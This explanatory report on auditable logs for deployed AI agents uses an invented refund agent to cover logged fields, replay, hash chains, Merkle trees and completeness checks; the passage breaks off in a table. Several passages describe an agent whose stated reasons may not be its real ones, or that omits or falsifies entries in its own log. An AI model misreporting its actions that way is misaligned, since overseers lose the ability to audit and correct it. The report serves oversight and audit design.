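# Continuous ethical logs for deployed AI: can they support regulatory audit and rollback?

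## What is a continuous ethical log, and what is it meant to do?

A continuous ethical log is an ongoing record of what a deployed AI system does, together with the rules, approvals and stated reasons that bear on whether it acted acceptably. Its supporters want it to give early warning when a system goes wrong, evidence about who is responsible, and enough information to correct the failure. The phrase is not an established technical term, but engineers, lawyers and roboticists have worked on much the same thing under other names, and most of what is known about it comes from their work.

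In an invented example, an online retailer uses an AI system to handle refund requests. The system reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and then pays or refuses. It handles 100,000 sessions a day, where a session is one customer's exchange from start to finish. For each session, the software logs 20 entries, or events, such as the incoming message, the order record and the decision, which makes 2 million events a day. One day the company switches to a new version of the system, which wrongly refuses a refund in 1 session out of 10,000, or ten sessions a day.

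The refund system is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps rather than only answering questions. It is misaligned if it pursues aims or follows rules that differ from those its developers, its operators or the law intended, even if it has no hostile plan. A stable tendency to refuse a certain kind of valid claim would count as misalignment, even if nobody could say where the tendency came from, but a single arithmetic error would not. On the first day, nobody knows whether an error or such a tendency caused the ten refusals.

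European Union law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. If the company bought its agent from a software firm, the firm is the provider, the company is the deployer, and each holds part of the evidence. An audit uses evidence to check a system, and the people who run it, against stated rules. Companies audit themselves, but in a regulatory audit a public authority, or somebody acting under its rules, does the checking. Rollback means returning a system, its settings or its data to an earlier saved state, which in the example means going back to the previous version. To refund customers, the company needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one that nobody can erase.

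### A thing with several names

The nearest established term is "audit trail". Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define it as a time-ordered record that links technical facts about a large language model (its data, version, settings and test results) to the people who owned, approved or waived something. They want the record to be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect any later change. It also logs approvals and waivers as separate events, whereas most organisations leave them in email threads. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses the name "decision journals" for records of an agent's inputs, reasoning, policy conditions and actions, along with any human override. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible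 Machine Learning-based Applications*, consider using the logs that programmers keep for debugging as a means of auditing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" for the property that all of these records should secure, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards.

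Audit trails and continuous ethical logs overlap a good deal. An audit trail, as Ojewale and colleagues use the term, follows a model through its whole life, starting with the collection of training data, whereas a continuous ethical log concentrates on conduct after deployment, session by session. The word "ethical" adds a standard for judging that conduct. For example, any log should include an entry that reads "refund refused", but the entry becomes useful for judging the refusal once it also includes the policy in force that day, the version of the agent, the name of the manager who approved that version, and the reason the agent gave.

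### The ethical black box

The word "ethical" in the term comes from robotics. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the machine's relevant internal states. They argued that without such a record, investigators could not work out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and so could not establish responsibility. They also argued that the public was unlikely to trust the machines without that openness.

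*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft open standard, calls its recorder "ethical" because deploying a social robot (one that deals directly with people) without one would be irresponsible. The word therefore refers to the duty of the people who deploy the robot, not to what the recorder contains. The recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, the positions the motors actually reach, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons, all with date and time. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), written while he was programming a recorder, Winfield gives the example of a robot that turns left by 40 degrees, which would store a code for that decision and a short note about an obstacle on the right. Data flow only from robot to recorder, so that the recorder cannot disturb the robot. The draft standard acknowledges that this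 rule conflicts with another aim, which is for a robot to be able to tell a user why it just did something, because a robot that consulted its own recorder to answer would break the rule.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), published in the same year as the original proposal, suggested a more ambitious version. The box would store the successive internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the component that does its ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is plausible for a robot whose ethical rules are explicit steps in a program, but the language models inside today's agents have no such component to read out. The closest substitute is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, and nothing guarantees that this text matches whatever produced the action. The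 definition of a continuous ethical log therefore refers to stated reasons.

Winfield, Jirotka and others developed the idea in RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) gives the project's aims as writing a specification for the recorder and showing how investigators might use one. By 2022 the project had built and tested recorders for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO (Robohub, *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, 2022). The team also staged accidents with human volunteers, rather than crash-test dummies or computer simulations, because an investigation depends on witnesses as well as data.

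*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these enactments, held in February 2024. A volunteer played a warehouse worker who wears a powered suit on his arms. He scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later, working alone against advice, he collapses while lifting a box. The suit's recorder stored 12 values every second. Two investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed everyone and then read the data. Every value had dropped to zero at the moment of the collapse, so they concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. They were right, as the project team had planned the power cut. They could reach only a low-confidence answer about the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement by the suit at the time, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his colleague, but a fault that day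 had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the recorder.

This was one enactment with a planted cause, and the lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the project's framework for investigations, so it is more a demonstration than a test. It still exposed some small problems. The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of power loss, but then recommends that future recorders write a regular "heartbeat" entry, because a broken recorder could also produce a row of zeros. The investigators regretted not reading the data before the interviews, since it could have helped them ask sharper questions. They also warned against starting with the data, because logs are persuasive and contain only part of the story.

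The idea spread from robots to AI in general. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) lists the ethical black box among its recommended designs for AI systems, to record the behaviour of both the system and its operator, and notes that somebody must first decide which ethical measures to collect. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a black box with limited storage that writes new records over old ones, as the recorders in aircraft and cars do; a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. Overwriting suits collisions, which people notice at once, but it does not suit AI systems in general. Ten wrong refusals among 100,000 sessions might go unnoticed for months, and by then a log that had overwritten the first weeks would be of little use.

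### What a log contributes to accountability

Winfield and Jirotka claimed that the recorder is an essential part of establishing accountability. How large a part depends on what accountability means, and the definition that fits best here comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). Writing about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a word for anything good about government. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences need not be punishments. In many countries an ombudsman cannot fine anyone but still obtains redress for people.

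Bovens acknowledges that some scholars dispute that last element and think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. He answers that being held to account differs from merely handing over information because the forum could impose consequences, even if it never does. On either view, openness alone is not enough, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to examine it or answer questions about it.

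In the refund example, the company is the actor and a consumer authority is the forum. The log serves only as material for the company's explanation. The authority could learn from it that the new version refused a particular claim on a particular day, and that a named manager had approved the version. It would have to question the company to find out why the manager thought the testing was sufficient, and to judge whether that reason was good enough. The agent does not become the actor by recording its reasons. *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, by Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, makes a similar point about robots that can explain themselves. It argues that investigators should not take the robot's account at face value, and that the recorder is a safety mechanism only as part of a human investigation.

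A log can do harm if nobody is able to question the organisation that produced it, because, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns, a visible record of actions can become a substitute for responsibility. The paper also argues that more logging is not always better, since detailed records expose customers and workers. It asks organisations to say publicly who may challenge an action and what evidence a challenge requires. A customer who has lost the price of a pair of shoes cannot see the agent's internal record and probably does not know that the software firm exists.

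The black-box tradition also contains a tension between learning and accountability. In the 2020 framework, Winfield and colleagues adopt the principle from aviation and medicine that an investigation exists for learning. It establishes what happened, why, and what to change, and safety-critical industries typically keep it separate from any inquiry into blame so that staff will speak openly. Bovens's forum, by contrast, may impose consequences. One log can serve both purposes, but a company that expects to be fined based on its own records has a motive to record less, and a rule against using the records that way leaves the consumer authority without evidence. Bovens counts learning among his three standards for judging an accountability arrangement, so he would not accept that the two purposes exclude each other. Whoever designs the log still has to decide which purpose governs each entry.

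### Detecting, attributing, recovering

The ethical black box was designed for accidents that somebody already knew about, such as a worker's fall in a warehouse. In the refund case, a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses may take the answer as final, and the company sees a refusal like thousands of others. So the log also has to help detect errors, which the flight recorder never had to do. It might do this through a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads logs and flags suspect behaviour. But a wrong refusal and a right one leave the same entry. To tell them apart, the monitor or a human reader has to compare the decision with the order and with the policy as it stood that day, which is possible only if the log holds both.

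Attribution starts once somebody knows that the refusals are wrong. The software firm's new version may be misreading the policy, or the company may have reworded the policy in the same week and the agent may be following the new wording faithfully. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar case, an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version was running, which instructions and settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone had slipped in an emergency fix. In many organisations, they say, those facts are scattered across several tools and email threads. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations in which an AI system's power to act outruns the means of assigning responsibility and remedying harm. One cause it gives is that no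 single party controls every link in the chain. A log kept only by the deployer doesn't cover the inside of the provider's model, so a change there may leave no trace in the log except a new version number.

Recovery needs a different set of facts. *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes that records help organisations to repair and debug a system after an incident and to stop it from recurring. For the refund agent, repair looks easy because the log gives the date of the version change, and the company can go back to the previous version. Compensating customers is harder, because restoring the old version does not identify the people the agent wrongly refused. After thirty days there are 300 of them, and the company has to find them among 3 million sessions and work out how much it owes each one. If the log has no field that separates them from the customers whom the agent refused correctly,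 the company must re-examine every refusal since the change or wait for people to complain.

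## What must be recorded for an auditor to reconstruct what happened?

To reassess a refusal, an auditor needs a record of the information the agent had when it refused. For the refund agent, that record has eleven fields. The invented entry below covers one of the ten wrong refusals on the day the company switched versions.

| Field | Entry | Auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 April 2026, 10:42:07 UTC, event 18 of 20 | When did this happen, and what came before it? |
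| Session | 7F3A-0092 | Which other entries belong to this customer's exchange? |
| Model version | Refund agent 4.2, running on the supplier's model release of 18 March | Did the old version or the new one decide? |
| System prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) and settings | Prompt no. 31; randomness setting 0.3 | Had the company changed its instructions? |
| Input | "The shoes don't fit. I'd like my money back." | What did the customer ask for? |
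| Retrieved data | Order 58213: €85, ordered 2 March, delivered 9 March; refund policy no. 12 | What information did the agent have? |
| Tool call and result | Order lookup, succeeded; no call to the payment service | What did the agent do? |
| Permission used | Refunds up to €200, granted by the head of customer service, valid to 30 June | Was it allowed to decide this alone? |
| Rule applied | Policy no. 12, section 3: refund within 30 days of delivery | Which rule should have settled the claim? |
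| Refusal or escalation | Refused, not passed to a human; stated reason: "33 days since purchase" | How did the claim end? |
| Human approval | None for this refusal; release approval A-117, 2 April | Who let this version loose on customers? |

An auditor can easily find the mistake by comparing the fields. The policy counts 30 days from delivery, the shoes arrived on 9 March, and the customer wrote 26 days later. The agent counted from the day of the order and got 33. If the log had kept only the outcome and the stated reason, the refusal would have looked correct, since 33 is more than 30.

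The company can use the same fields to find other customers who were wrongly refused. If the delivery date has its own field, a program can pick out every refusal since 4 April that was made fewer than 30 days after delivery. The search will miss wrong refusals that have another cause. The entry also doesn't show why the agent counted from the wrong day, and the reason the agent stated may not be the real one.

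The agent consists of several parts that change on different days, so a single version number would not be enough. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to give version numbers to prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies as well, and to record who changed each one and when. Otherwise the auditor cannot tell the supplier's changes from the company's own.

Permission is hard to record because authority can pass through several agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a chain in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an acting agent, which calls a tool. Existing access-control software reduces this chain to one member, typically the most recent caller. A refund log built on such software would show that the payment service received a request from the refund agent, but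 not that a manager gave the agent a limit of €200. Tallam proposes storing the whole chain and limiting an agent's authority to what every link permits, excluding expired permissions. In Tallam's own trials of the core software, the evidence could always be reconstructed, but a full test with a live agent has not yet been done.

Tallam also argues that "allow" and "deny" are too few outcomes for an agent, and adds pausing, escalating to a human, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it and rolling it back. A refund log needs a similar range of outcomes. If the agent passes a claim to a human who never answers, the customer has in effect been refused, but a log that allows only "paid" and "refused" cannot record that the claim was escalated and left unanswered.

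Storage is a small problem. At 2 kilobytes an entry, 2 million events a day take up 4 gigabytes, or about 730 gigabytes over six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. Two kilobytes is about 300 words, enough for the entry in the table but not for the full text of the prompt and the policy. If every entry included those too, at perhaps 40 kilobytes each, six months would take up 14.6 terabytes. The company can avoid this by storing each version of the policy once and putting only its number in the entry, as long as it never deletes an old version. Images take more space. In Winfield and colleagues' example of a social robot, the recorder stores a camera frame of about 307 kilobytes every ten seconds. A robot running all day would produce about 2.7 gigabytes of images, two thirds of what the refund agent logs in a day for 100,000 customers.

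Reading is the larger burden. At ten seconds per event, one person working around the clock would need 231 days to read one day of the refund log.

### Approvals and waivers

Somebody approved the version that refused the shoes, even though nobody approved the refusal itself. Ojewale and colleagues put such human decisions in the same time-ordered file as the technical events, as three types of entry. An approval records that a person authorised a dataset, a release or a wider rollout. A risk waiver records a departure from the usual controls, with a time limit or a restricted scope. An attestation records a statement that somebody vouches for, such as that testing was complete. Each entry names the person who made the decision and gives the reason, the versions it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

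Suppose the head of customer service released version 4.2 before the tests on late deliveries had finished. A waiver would record her reason, the deadline for finishing the tests, and which customers she allowed the agent to serve in the meantime. The auditor could then question her about a decision she had signed, instead of asking the whole department what they remembered.

Every event in the trail has the same common fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. Three more fields protect against alteration. Everything else goes into a free-form field called "details", which would include the customer's message, the delivery date, the permission, the rule and the session number. An auditor can use the common fields to find out which version was live in March and who approved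 it, but finding out why a particular customer got no money depends on what the company chose to put under "details".

Ojewale and colleagues allow industries to fix this with "profiles", which add required fields and ordering rules. A profile for high-risk systems might require an approval before any entry that records a completed deployment. A program can check the whole file against such a rule and find a missing approval even if nobody thought to look for it.

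They also built a small open-source Python library to show that the design works. One part attaches to a training script with a few lines of code and writes an entry whenever training starts, finishes a pass through the data or produces a test result. Another part sits between a web application and the model and records each request and response. A command-line tool prompts managers for the owner, reason and scope of an approval or waiver, so they never have to work with the application's code. All entries go into one file, which a checking program can verify.

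The library shows that ordinary tools can produce such a trail. Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead modest but give no measurements. They tried out the trail on two imaginary cases, a bank and a hospital, and leave to future research whether auditors can use such a trail and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour.

By default the library also omits the full text of requests and responses, which the refund auditor needs most. It stores a hash of each, a short fingerprint computed from the text, along with an optional preview that the company can black out. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, so an auditor can confirm that a transcript handed over by the company is the original. Storing fingerprints also saves space and protects customers' privacy, because nobody can work back from a fingerprint to the text. For the same reason, the fingerprint is useless if the company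 has deleted the transcript. Ojewale and colleagues therefore expect the trail to point to a fuller log under stricter access rules, and the reconstruction depends on that log still existing.

### What developers log in practice

Most developers appear to record much less than this. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Every project used at least one of 20 software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security, so the sample should favour careful developers. They found 2,937 logging statements (lines of code that write to a log) and classified a random sample of 340.

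Of the 340 logging statements, 249 (73.2%) recorded no measurement and were mostly debugging messages. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance figures such as accuracy, and 15 recorded the model's learned parameters. The researchers could not classify the other 11, and none of the rest recorded a measure of fairness, privacy or explainability. The projects did use specialist libraries for these properties, but they did not log the results. Of 5,733 calls to the libraries, 5,120 concerned privacy and 118 concerned fairness.

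The study looked at public code, and much of what it describes is model training. A bank's private system may log a good deal more. The accompanying survey is too small to settle the matter, since only 22 of the 2,735 contributors contacted replied. One respondent, asked whether current logging supported responsible AI, answered, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing."

The missing measures belong in different places, so they can't all be added to each refund entry. Fairness is measured across many decisions. One measure that Foalem and colleagues want developers to log, the disparate impact ratio, divides the share of favourable outcomes in one group by the share in another. If the agent paid 60% of claims written in Polish and 80% of those written in English, the ratio would be 0.75. To calculate it, an auditor needs the customer's language in every entry, which adds personal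 data to the log. The company could instead calculate the ratio each week and log only the result, but then the auditor has to trust the company's arithmetic.

The study's privacy measures, epsilon and delta, limit how much any one person's data can affect what a model learns, so they belong in the record of a training run. Its explainability measure, SHAP values, attributes a share of one prediction to each input. SHAP values work well for a credit-scoring model with a fixed list of inputs but poorly for a conversation.

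### The draft standards

Three documents are meant to standardise what a log must hold, and none was a finished standard in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, from the two main international standards organisations, covers AI systems of every kind. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that month that it had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production left. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026, so the standard is probably out by now.

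The European document, prEN 18229-1, is further behind. A standards distributor's catalogue lists it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), by the European standards committee CEN, and shows that it went out for comment on 28 May 2026. According to Smith, the international text supplies the technical specification and the European one ties it to the EU's AI Act, so a company following the European standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal duty. The draft does not yet create that presumption.

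In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published draft 0.1 of their standard for robots. On Robohub, Winfield called it incomplete because it specified only the data and their format. He promised further versions, but none appears to have followed.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes the requirements in the November 2025 ISO draft and an earlier text of the European standard. The final versions may differ.

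| Document | What triggers an entry | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box, draft 0.1 | The clock: by default every 2 seconds for movement and short-range sensors, and every 10 seconds or more for camera images. Also a user's commands and the robot's replies | In each entry, the date, the time on the recorder's clock and the robot's, the entry's length and a checksum. Once per recorder, the robot's name, its maker and a responsible person with contact details |
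| ISO/IEC 24970, draft of 2025 | Operation (software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes), automated monitoring (attacks, bias, drift) and human oversight | Error codes, severity and context; retries, escalation and recovery; times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers |
| prEN 18229-1, as of December 2025 | Changes inside the system, such as its performance or data, and outside it, such as its users. Risk management identifies which events matter | Events that the provider needs for monitoring after release and the deployer needs for monitoring use; special provisions for remote biometric identification |

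A log could meet the robot standard and still be useless to an investigator. The standard makes the robot's version number, sensor readings, decisions and reasons optional, because robots differ so much in what they carry. A robot that logs decisions records each one as a number from 0 to 9999, and each manufacturer decides what the numbers mean, so an investigator would need a separate code book for each manufacturer.

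The ISO draft fits the refund agent better, because a user's request and its outcome each trigger an entry. But the required content, as VDE summarises it, is mostly about errors, and the wrong refusal produced no error code because the lookup succeeded, the agent replied, and the software worked as designed. The company decides whether the entry includes the delivery date, since the draft makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log. The draft's clause on traceability only recommends timestamps, although VDE lists them among the required content. The draft requires logs to let a reader trace one event to another only where managing risk makes this necessary and where it is technically feasible.

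This looseness is reasonable because, as the draft's introduction acknowledges, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and what matters changes with its users and surroundings. A fixed list of fields that suited both a refund agent and a face-recognition camera would be very short. In exchange, the company must explain and justify in its technical documentation how it chose the events, and specify what happens when the log's memory fills up. The auditor therefore needs that documentation along with the log. If the delivery date is missing from the log, the documentation should show whether the company considered it and left it out.

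### Why a replay may not repeat the decision

Even with a full record, an auditor often cannot reproduce an agent's mistake by running the case again. Ordinary software usually gives the same output when the same program receives the same input, but an agent may give a different one.

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time and usually picks each piece at random, with likelier pieces picked more often, so the same claim can end in a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. The company can turn this randomness off, but small differences may remain because a supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and rounding can vary with the mix of requests. Suppose version 4.2 refuses the claim for the shoes one time in five. If the auditor replays the claim ten times, there is an 11% chance that the agent pays every time and the auditor sees no fault.

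On the first day, nobody knew whether the ten refusals came from random error or a stable tendency. A single replay cannot settle this, but the company can put each of the ten claims through version 4.2 a hundred times. If the agent errs at random in 1 session out of 10,000, the thousand runs should produce about 0.1 wrong refusals, so most likely none. If it always counts from the order date, nearly all thousand will be refusals. Real results may fall between these, but the expected counts are so far apart that even a rough test should separate the two explanations. The test also does not rely on the agent's account of its own reasons.

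Replaying a decision that version 4.2 of a model made in April requires version 4.2, which the company may no longer be able to run. Ojewale and colleagues point out that suppliers may keep patching and retraining a model after a customer has deployed it. If the company logged only the product's general name, a replay in June runs on whatever model the supplier sells under that name in June. Logging the exact release number solves this only while the supplier keeps that release available. For suppliers that will not share their own logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest publishing signed references with version identifiers and fingerprints of the model files. An auditor could then check that the model offered for a replay is the one that ran in April, without seeing inside it.

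Other parts of the agent also belong to other firms, such as the courier's tracking service or the payment company's software. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) used 74 publications to draw up 43 requirements for auditing whether AI systems perform reliably when conditions change, and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, about external components and suppliers. The study concerns robustness tests, not investigations of past incidents, but an investigator has the same difficulty when somebody else controls a component and can change it without notice.

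Even components that stay the same return different data later. By the time of the audit, order 58213 may carry a note that a human has refunded the customer after a complaint, and an agent that reads the note will not decide as it did in April. A replay connected to the live payment service could also pay the customer twice. The auditor therefore has to disconnect the agent from live services and give it the stored results, so the log must keep the order record as the agent received it, not just a note that the lookup succeeded. Even without a replay, that record and the policy are enough to show that the refusal was wrong, because anyone can check the 26 days against the policy.

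## How can anyone know that the log is complete and unaltered?

An auditor who checks the 26 days against the policy has to trust that the entry still reads as it did on 4 April. Somebody at the company who feared a fine could change the delivery date in the log from 9 March to 4 March. The customer would then appear to have written 31 days after delivery, and the refusal would look correct. Deleting the entry, or never writing it, would also hide the mistake. Cryptography can expose changes and deletions if somebody outside the company helps, but it cannot expose an event that nobody recorded. Showing that the log is complete, meaning that it holds every event it should, therefore takes other evidence.

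### Sealing a day's entries

The basic tool is the hash, the fingerprint that Ojewale and colleagues store in place of a customer's message. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes. Changing "9 March" to "4 March" in an entry gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash. If the auditor had kept the hash of the shoe entry since 4 April, she could hash the entry again in June, compare the two, and see that somebody had changed it. But to check every entry this way, she would have to keep 2 million hashes, or 64 megabytes, a day.

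A hash chain reduces this to a single hash. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", the hash of entry number n is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

This value depends on entry n and on the previous hash, which depends on the one before it, and so on back to the start of the log. If somebody changes the delivery date, the hash of that entry no longer matches the copy in the next one. To hide the mismatch, they have to recompute every later entry in the log.

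These methods are older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealed records of agent sessions, traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping and describes how Schneier and Kelsey later used them to protect logs on computers that an attacker might take over. The methods also take little computing time. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a sealed log on synthetic agent events and measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. At that speed, sealing the refund agent's 2 million daily events would take about a minute and a half.

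But rewriting them would take about as long. Someone who controls the whole file could change the delivery date and recompute three months of later entries in two and a half hours, and the resulting chain would be internally consistent despite the false date. The chain protects the log only if someone else already holds one of the later hashes.

A chain is also slow to check because a reader has to verify it entry by entry, as *Right to History* (2026) points out. For one pair of shoes, that could mean handling 2 million entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs.

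Suppose a log has four entries, whose hashes are a, b, c and d. The company joins a and b and hashes the result to get e. It does the same with c and d to get f, and then with e and f to get a single hash, the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company gives the auditor that entry, d and e. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f to get the root. If her result matches the root she already trusts, the entry was in the log when the company computed the root, and nobody has changed it since.

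With 2 million entries, the first round of pairing leaves 1 million hashes, the second leaves 500,000, and after 21 rounds one is left. The auditor needs one neighbouring hash from each round, so the proof consists of 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes. If the log held a whole year's 730 million events, the proof would need only 30 hashes. The proof also contains no other customer's messages. Building the tree is quick too. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a program that processes more than 130,000 entries a second. At that rate, one day of the refund log would take about 15 seconds.

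### Why somebody else must sign and keep the root

The auditor still needs a reason to trust the root. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anybody with the matching public key can check who signed a text and whether it has changed since. But an agent that can use the private key can sign a false log, and a company that alone holds the key can rewrite April's entries in June and sign the log again. So the signature has to depend on somebody else as well. The company could split the key among three holders so that signing requires any two of them, or it could sign the root itself and ask an outside witness to sign too.

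Engineers are designing this second kind of arrangement for the certificates that prove a website's identity. In *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which writes internet standards, the issuer signs its own log, and other parties who verify that the log works correctly also sign it. The refund company's witness could do some checking too, without reading any customer's messages. *Right to History* defines a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that shows yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's.

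The witness must also keep the root, because a company could maintain two logs. The log for the consumer authority might give 4 March as the date the shoes arrive, while the log for the company's own engineers gives 9 March. Each log is consistent with itself, so checking either one alone will not reveal the deception. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried this at ten places in a log of 10,000 artificial events. Their hash chain and Merkle tree together caught every edited, deleted or reordered entry but none of the duplicate histories. When they placed the roots outside the operator's control, they caught all ten. They wrote both the attacks and the checks, so the result confirms that the design works as intended but gives little evidence of how well it would work against an inventive attacker.

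The witness has to store only 32 bytes a day, about 12 kilobytes a year. But with daily roots, someone who takes over the company's computer at noon can rewrite the morning's entries before the root goes out at midnight. Hourly roots would limit such rewriting to at most an hour's entries. If the company loses the log itself, the witness can prove only that a log existed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues send their roots to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events if the operator sends one root for every 100 events on a low-fee network. They argue that a blockchain is worth having when two organisations have a dispute and did not agree on a witness beforehand. They accept that a time-stamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree in advance, as the refund company and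 the consumer authority can. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and recording what agents do, relies on an outside time-stamping service, and notes that EU law presumes the integrity of records sealed by a qualified service.

### What the seal leaves open

A valid proof doesn't show that an entry was correct when it was written. Suppose that the order system returned 9 March and a fault in the agent's software wrote 4 March into the log. The company hashes the entry, builds the tree, signs the root and sends it to the witness. Months later the 21 hashes lead to the right root, and the proof succeeds. It shows that the entry hasn't changed since the company sealed it, but the date is still wrong, so the proof doesn't help the customer. The same problem arises if an attacker takes over the machine and writes false entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that nobody can trust entries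 written after a takeover, however well they are sealed, and that sealing protects only the entries written before it.

An entry can also be genuine but prove less than it seems to. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the log holds a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching record. The log entry establishes only that the chat window recorded a confirmation. If the server's records are complete for the period, this one email refutes the firm's claim. Similarly, a line in the refund log reading "approved by a manager" is weak evidence if the agent wrote it. A record from the system where the manager signed in and approved that particular refund is much stronger evidence.

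Missing events are harder still to detect, and Zhao gives a short proof of why. In one version of 4 April, the agent handles 100,000 sessions and logs them all. In another, it handles the same sessions and one more, in which it wrongly refuses a customer and logs nothing. The entries, chain, tree, signatures and the root that the witness holds are identical in both versions, so an auditor who has only these must reach the same conclusion about both. If she concludes that the log is complete, she is wrong about the second version, and if she concludes that it is incomplete, she is wrong about the first. Without further evidence, she cannot tell whether the log is complete.

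The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents any, and that independent recorders are accurate. The first assumption is generous to the company, since a company that also invents entries is harder to audit. The argument implies that claims about agents are easier to refute than to confirm. One well-documented violation refutes "every refund followed the policy", but confirming it requires records in which any violation would have appeared.

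*Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify that its log is complete and unaltered without trusting the operator. That is fair if "complete" means that nobody has removed a sealed entry, but by Zhao's argument it cannot be true of actions that never reached the log. Zhao also reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The experiment covers only 28 cases, but its result for the omissions is what the proof predicts.

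### Records that the agent does not write

The company's best defence is to have a separate program, called a gateway, do the logging instead of the agent. The refund agent reaches the order system and the payment service by sending requests, and the company can route all of them through the gateway, which records each one and passes it on. The agent then needs no permission to write to the log or change it. The log is complete only if every route to the payment service goes through the gateway, which is why Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly leave completeness out of their system's goals. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to switch the recording off, but they have not built it.

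The company also has to decide what happens when the recorder fails. Tallam's architecture follows a "fail-closed" rule: no action goes ahead unless every layer of control that applies to it confirms it. If the company extended the rule to logging, the payment service would refuse any refund that the gateway had not recorded first, but a broken recorder would then stop all refunds. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a similar rule for website certificates. Its goal is for browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that does not appear in a public log, which would make a certificate useless if its issuer skipped the log.

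Sequence numbers reveal some omissions. *Right to History* requires the events in a log to be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without a gap, so if the shoe session has events 17 and 19 but no 18, something is missing. But if the agent assigns the numbers, an action it never logs leaves no gap. The gateway should therefore number each request as it arrives. Numbering still wouldn't reveal that the recorder stopped at the end of the day, because a log that ends at event 1,900,000 has no gap either. The regular "heartbeat" entry that Winfield and colleagues recommended after the exoskeleton exercise would help detect this.

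The company can then compare its log with a record that someone else keeps, a check that accountants call reconciliation. Zhao recommends checking the log against the outside record and the outside record against the log. For refunds, the obvious outside record is the bank's ledger.

| What the auditor finds | What may explain it |
|---|---|
| A refund of the same amount in both records | The agent paid the refund and logged it |
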